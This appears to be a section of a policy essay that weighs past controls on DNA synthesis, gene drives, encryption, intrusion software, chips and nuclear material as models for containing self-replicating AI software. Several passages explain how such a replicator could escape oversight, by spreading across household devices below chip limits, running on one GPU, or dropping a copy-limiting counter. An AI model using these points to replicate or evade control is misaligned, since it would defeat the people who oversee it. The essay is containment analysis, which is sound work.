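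Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four patched tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two worked reliably on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. After the upgrades, all four scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 at that length, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Wittmann and colleagues warn that sequence-based screening will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Filters that look for a worm's signature have the same weakness.

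The suppliers did far worse than the software. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes test orders placed with 38 suppliers, with the knowledge of law enforcement, for parts of the genetic code of a dangerous virus and a toxin. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the orders, and only one of those asked for proof of authorisation. Several had noticed what they were selling, but explained that the orders were legal and that delaying them would send customers elsewhere.

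A legal duty gives DNA suppliers a reason to screen orders. After France publicised its rules on certain DNA fragments in 2024, suppliers to French researchers adopted screening tools that they had previously declined even when the tools were free. But a determined buyer can still evade screening by finding one careless supplier. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, and American rules do not bind those that sell outside the United States.

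Of these controls, DNA screening is the best model for stopping an API-based replicator, because the API provider can refuse requests much as a DNA supplier refuses orders. It is less useful against a weight-based replicator. The closest equivalent to the rule for benchtop machines would be a processor that needed authorisation for every job. The owner of a DNA synthesiser may tolerate that because the machine has only one use, but a computer's owner would have to hand over a record of everything they used it for.

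### Gene drives and self-spreading vaccines

Biology offers the closest parallel to self-replicating software, because some biologists deliberately build things that copy themselves in the wild. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing it to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, often by copying itself onto the partner chromosome, so it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria.

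Let p be the drive's share of the population's copies of that gene, and let c be the probability that it copies itself in an animal that inherited it from only one parent. If animals mate at random and the drive does no harm, the share rises in each generation by

cp(1 − p)

The equation for a worm's growth has the same form, with the contact rate β in place of c. If c is 1, a gene drive that starts at 1% passes 99% in nine generations. Real drives are slower, because they usually harm their carriers and some animals develop resistance. Still, in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London eliminated caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within seven to eleven generations.

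Biologists have designed gene drives that should stop spreading on their own. A daisy-chain drive has several elements, each helping the next one spread. In a chain of three, C drives B and B drives A, but nothing drives C. Any harm that C does to its carriers gradually removes it from the population, after which B loses its advantage and then A does. A threshold drive spreads only where its carriers exceed a certain share of the population. If a few carriers stray into a neighbouring population, the drive should therefore die out there, and people can reverse the drive by releasing enough wild animals without it.

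Authorised software could carry a counter that limits how many generations of copies it produces, like the limit in a daisy-chain gene drive. If the original is allowed three generations of descendants, its copies are allowed two, their copies one, and the last generation none. If each program also makes at most three copies, there will never be more than 40 programs, including the original. The limit fails if an error or an attacker changes the counter, much as a rare genetic rearrangement could let a daisy chain sustain itself. A criminal would leave the counter out, so the limit can prevent accidents but not attacks.

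World Health Organization guidance recommends testing modified mosquitoes in stages, first in laboratory and cage studies, then in confined field trials and then in limited open releases, with monitoring after wider use. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which do not include the United States, agreed that countries should assess the risks of each gene drive before any release. They also called for the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities, where appropriate. National regulators decide whether to allow a release. In August 2025 Burkina Faso stopped a malaria project days after the project released modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. By then nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

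A staged approach would also suit research on self-replicating software, with each stage allowed only if a stop mechanism had worked in the one before. The approach has the same gap for software as for mosquitoes, since one country can approve a release that spreads to another, but software can cross the border faster.

Self-spreading vaccines use a harmless or weakened virus that passes from one animal to the next. Around 1999, Spanish researchers tested one on a small island off Menorca, where they vaccinated about half of the rabbits they caught. A month later, 56% of the unvaccinated rabbits they recaptured had antibodies. The vaccine never reached general use.

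Designers can make a self-spreading vaccine die out by keeping its reproduction number, R, below 1. Each vaccinated animal then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) immune animals, including itself, so a vaccine with R = 0.5 immunises two animals per dose on average. But R can rise to 1 or above if the virus evolves. Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from vaccinated children to others. In communities with low vaccination rates, it has sometimes regained the ability to paralyse, and in recent years such strains have paralysed more people than wild polio has. An AI agent that can rewrite its own instructions might similarly drift past a safe limit, without needing a mutation.

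### Encryption

Export controls on encryption, like limits on self-replicating software, apply to code. In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and exporters generally had to weaken it to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

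Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need an export licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling.

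The lawsuit was only one reason the government relaxed its export controls. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad after its release in 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book, which people overseas scanned. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the controls cost American companies sales while buyers abroad could get encryption elsewhere. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption to protect their customers. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail products after a single review, and let people publish source code if they notified the authorities.

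The old export rules continued to cause harm after they were lifted. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the weak export keys, which developers had never stopped supporting in their software.

Like encryption, open-weight models spread easily and many defenders use them. It is unclear whether American courts would treat model weights as speech, since people can read source code but learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. The *Bernstein* panel also objected to requiring a licence to publish, not to punishing what somebody does with a program. Robert Tappan Morris's conviction for releasing his worm raised no free-speech problem. Laws against unauthorised copying are therefore easier to defend in court than laws against publishing a program capable of it.

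### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 states to coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

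Security researchers objected that their work needs the same knowledge. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015 to carry out the entry, researchers warned that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company or to discuss it with a colleague from another country. Because of the legal uncertainty, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship that year of a hacking contest in Japan, held to find flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. The department dropped its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

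In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted ordinary software updates. The United States put its own version of the controls into effect in March 2022, with further exceptions for defensive work.

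The entry can expose a spyware company to scrutiny, because such a company has an address, customers and a reason to apply for a licence, but a government can still approve the sale. Israel, which is not a member but runs similar controls, licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. A criminal with a worm would not apply for a licence. For self-replicating software, the 2017 exemptions are more useful than the control. A law that banned writing or sharing such programs without such exemptions would have covered the Palisade and Toronto tests, and perhaps also a company that sent a sample of a new worm to a colleague abroad.

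### Chips as the fissile material of AI

Computing chips are the closest thing AI has to a scarce physical input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium and argues that states should know where high-end AI chips are and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. It suggests monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, and building location features into the chips. The comparison has a sound basis because few companies can make the most advanced chips and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model.

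*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

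Such limits might have prevented developers from training some of the models in the replication tests. By the earlier estimate, training Qwen3.6-27B took almost six times as much computing as the proposed limit. On the same assumption about training data, even Qwen3.5-9B would have taken about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would become less effective over time. It would also not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

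Chip controls fail almost completely once a small model is spreading through household devices. By Anthropic's estimate for the Kimwolf botnet, one TV box contributes about a fifty-thousandth of an H100's AI output, so it would take about 800,000 boxes to reach the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Even then, the boxes would be spread across 800,000 homes rather than grouped in one place, and each would draw no more electricity than a TV box normally does. The Toronto worm would also escape the rule, because its model needed only one GPU at a time.

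Nuclear inspectors can tolerate very small losses because a few grams of uranium or plutonium are far too little for a weapon. For a replicator, the significant quantity is one copy on one suitable machine, because that copy can make the rest. Scher and colleagues, however, designed their treaty to prevent superintelligence, not to contain worms. In addition to chip controls, Hendrycks and colleagues propose guarding model weights and having AI companies screen for misuse, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

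### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Goldstein notes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for something like the IAEA for advanced AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested similar models. The nuclear precedent is encouraging in one respect. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. One reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

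An AI treaty could offer a similar bargain while only a few countries can build the most capable models. Members would accept inspections of large data centres and limits on training in return for access to safe models. Inspectors could check that developers guard unreleased weights and test models for replication before publishing them. The United States and China would also share an interest in such a treaty, since neither benefits from an agent that nobody controls. Goldstein supports pursuing a treaty but calls the demands of monitoring and verification "staggering and perhaps insuperable".

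The treaty's bargain depends on a clear line between those who have the technology and those who do not. That line no longer exists for small open-weight models, because students, hospitals, companies and criminals in nearly every country have them. The treaty could bind the holders' governments, but a government cannot surrender files if it does not know where they are. The IAEA had repeatedly measured Iran's missing uranium, which weighs hundreds of kilograms, yet inspectors lost track of it once they could not enter the sites. A 4.5 GB model would be harder to track because it fits on a memory card.

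Inspections can also make a state feel less safe. The Business Times reports that attacks on Iran twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. A government that expected sabotage of its data centres might refuse to disclose where they are. Members can also leave a treaty, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on AI algorithms, and in the United States someone could again raise Bernstein's argument that the government may not require a licence to publish.

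Market rules may reach household devices more effectively than a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States requires screening from DNA suppliers that want to sell there, suppliers elsewhere may adopt it without any multilateral agreement. The EU's security requirements for connected products work the same way. A maker of cheap TV boxes that wanted European customers would have to secure its products, and might well sell the same version everywhere. Inspectors would not have to find copies of the software. The approach is weak against makers that sell only where no such rules exist, and against online sellers that ignore them.

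The table compares the cases on the six questions. Its last row describes a replicator that is built on a small open-weight model and spreads through household devices.

| Technology | Scarce input? | Visible violation? | Cost of a copy | Holders | Recall possible? | Defenders need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, fissile material | Often, at declared sites | Very high | Nine states | Yes, if inspectors can find the material | Not to block an attack, though some states rely on them for deterrence |
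| Chemical weapons | Partly, some ingredients | Sometimes, from quantities | Moderate | A few states and groups | Yes, by destroying stocks | Small samples, for protection and detection |
| Dangerous pathogens | Partly, samples and custom DNA | Rarely | Low once someone has a sample | Many laboratories | Not after an outbreak | Yes, for vaccines and tests |
| Gene drives and self-spreading vaccines | Expertise more than material | Yes, with field sampling | Almost nothing after release | A few laboratories | Uncertain | Possibly, against disease |
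| Strong encryption | No | Rarely | Almost nothing | Nearly everyone | No | Yes, constantly |
| Intrusion software | No | Rarely before use | Almost nothing | Companies, states, criminals and researchers | No | Yes, for testing |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, the chips themselves | Yes, in large data centres | Tens of thousands of dollars each | Many companies and states | Partly | Yes |
| Small AI replicator | No, ordinary devices are enough | Rarely, while it spreads slowly | A stolen device's time and bandwidth | Anyone with the weights and suitable software | No | The model, yes; the replicator, only for research |
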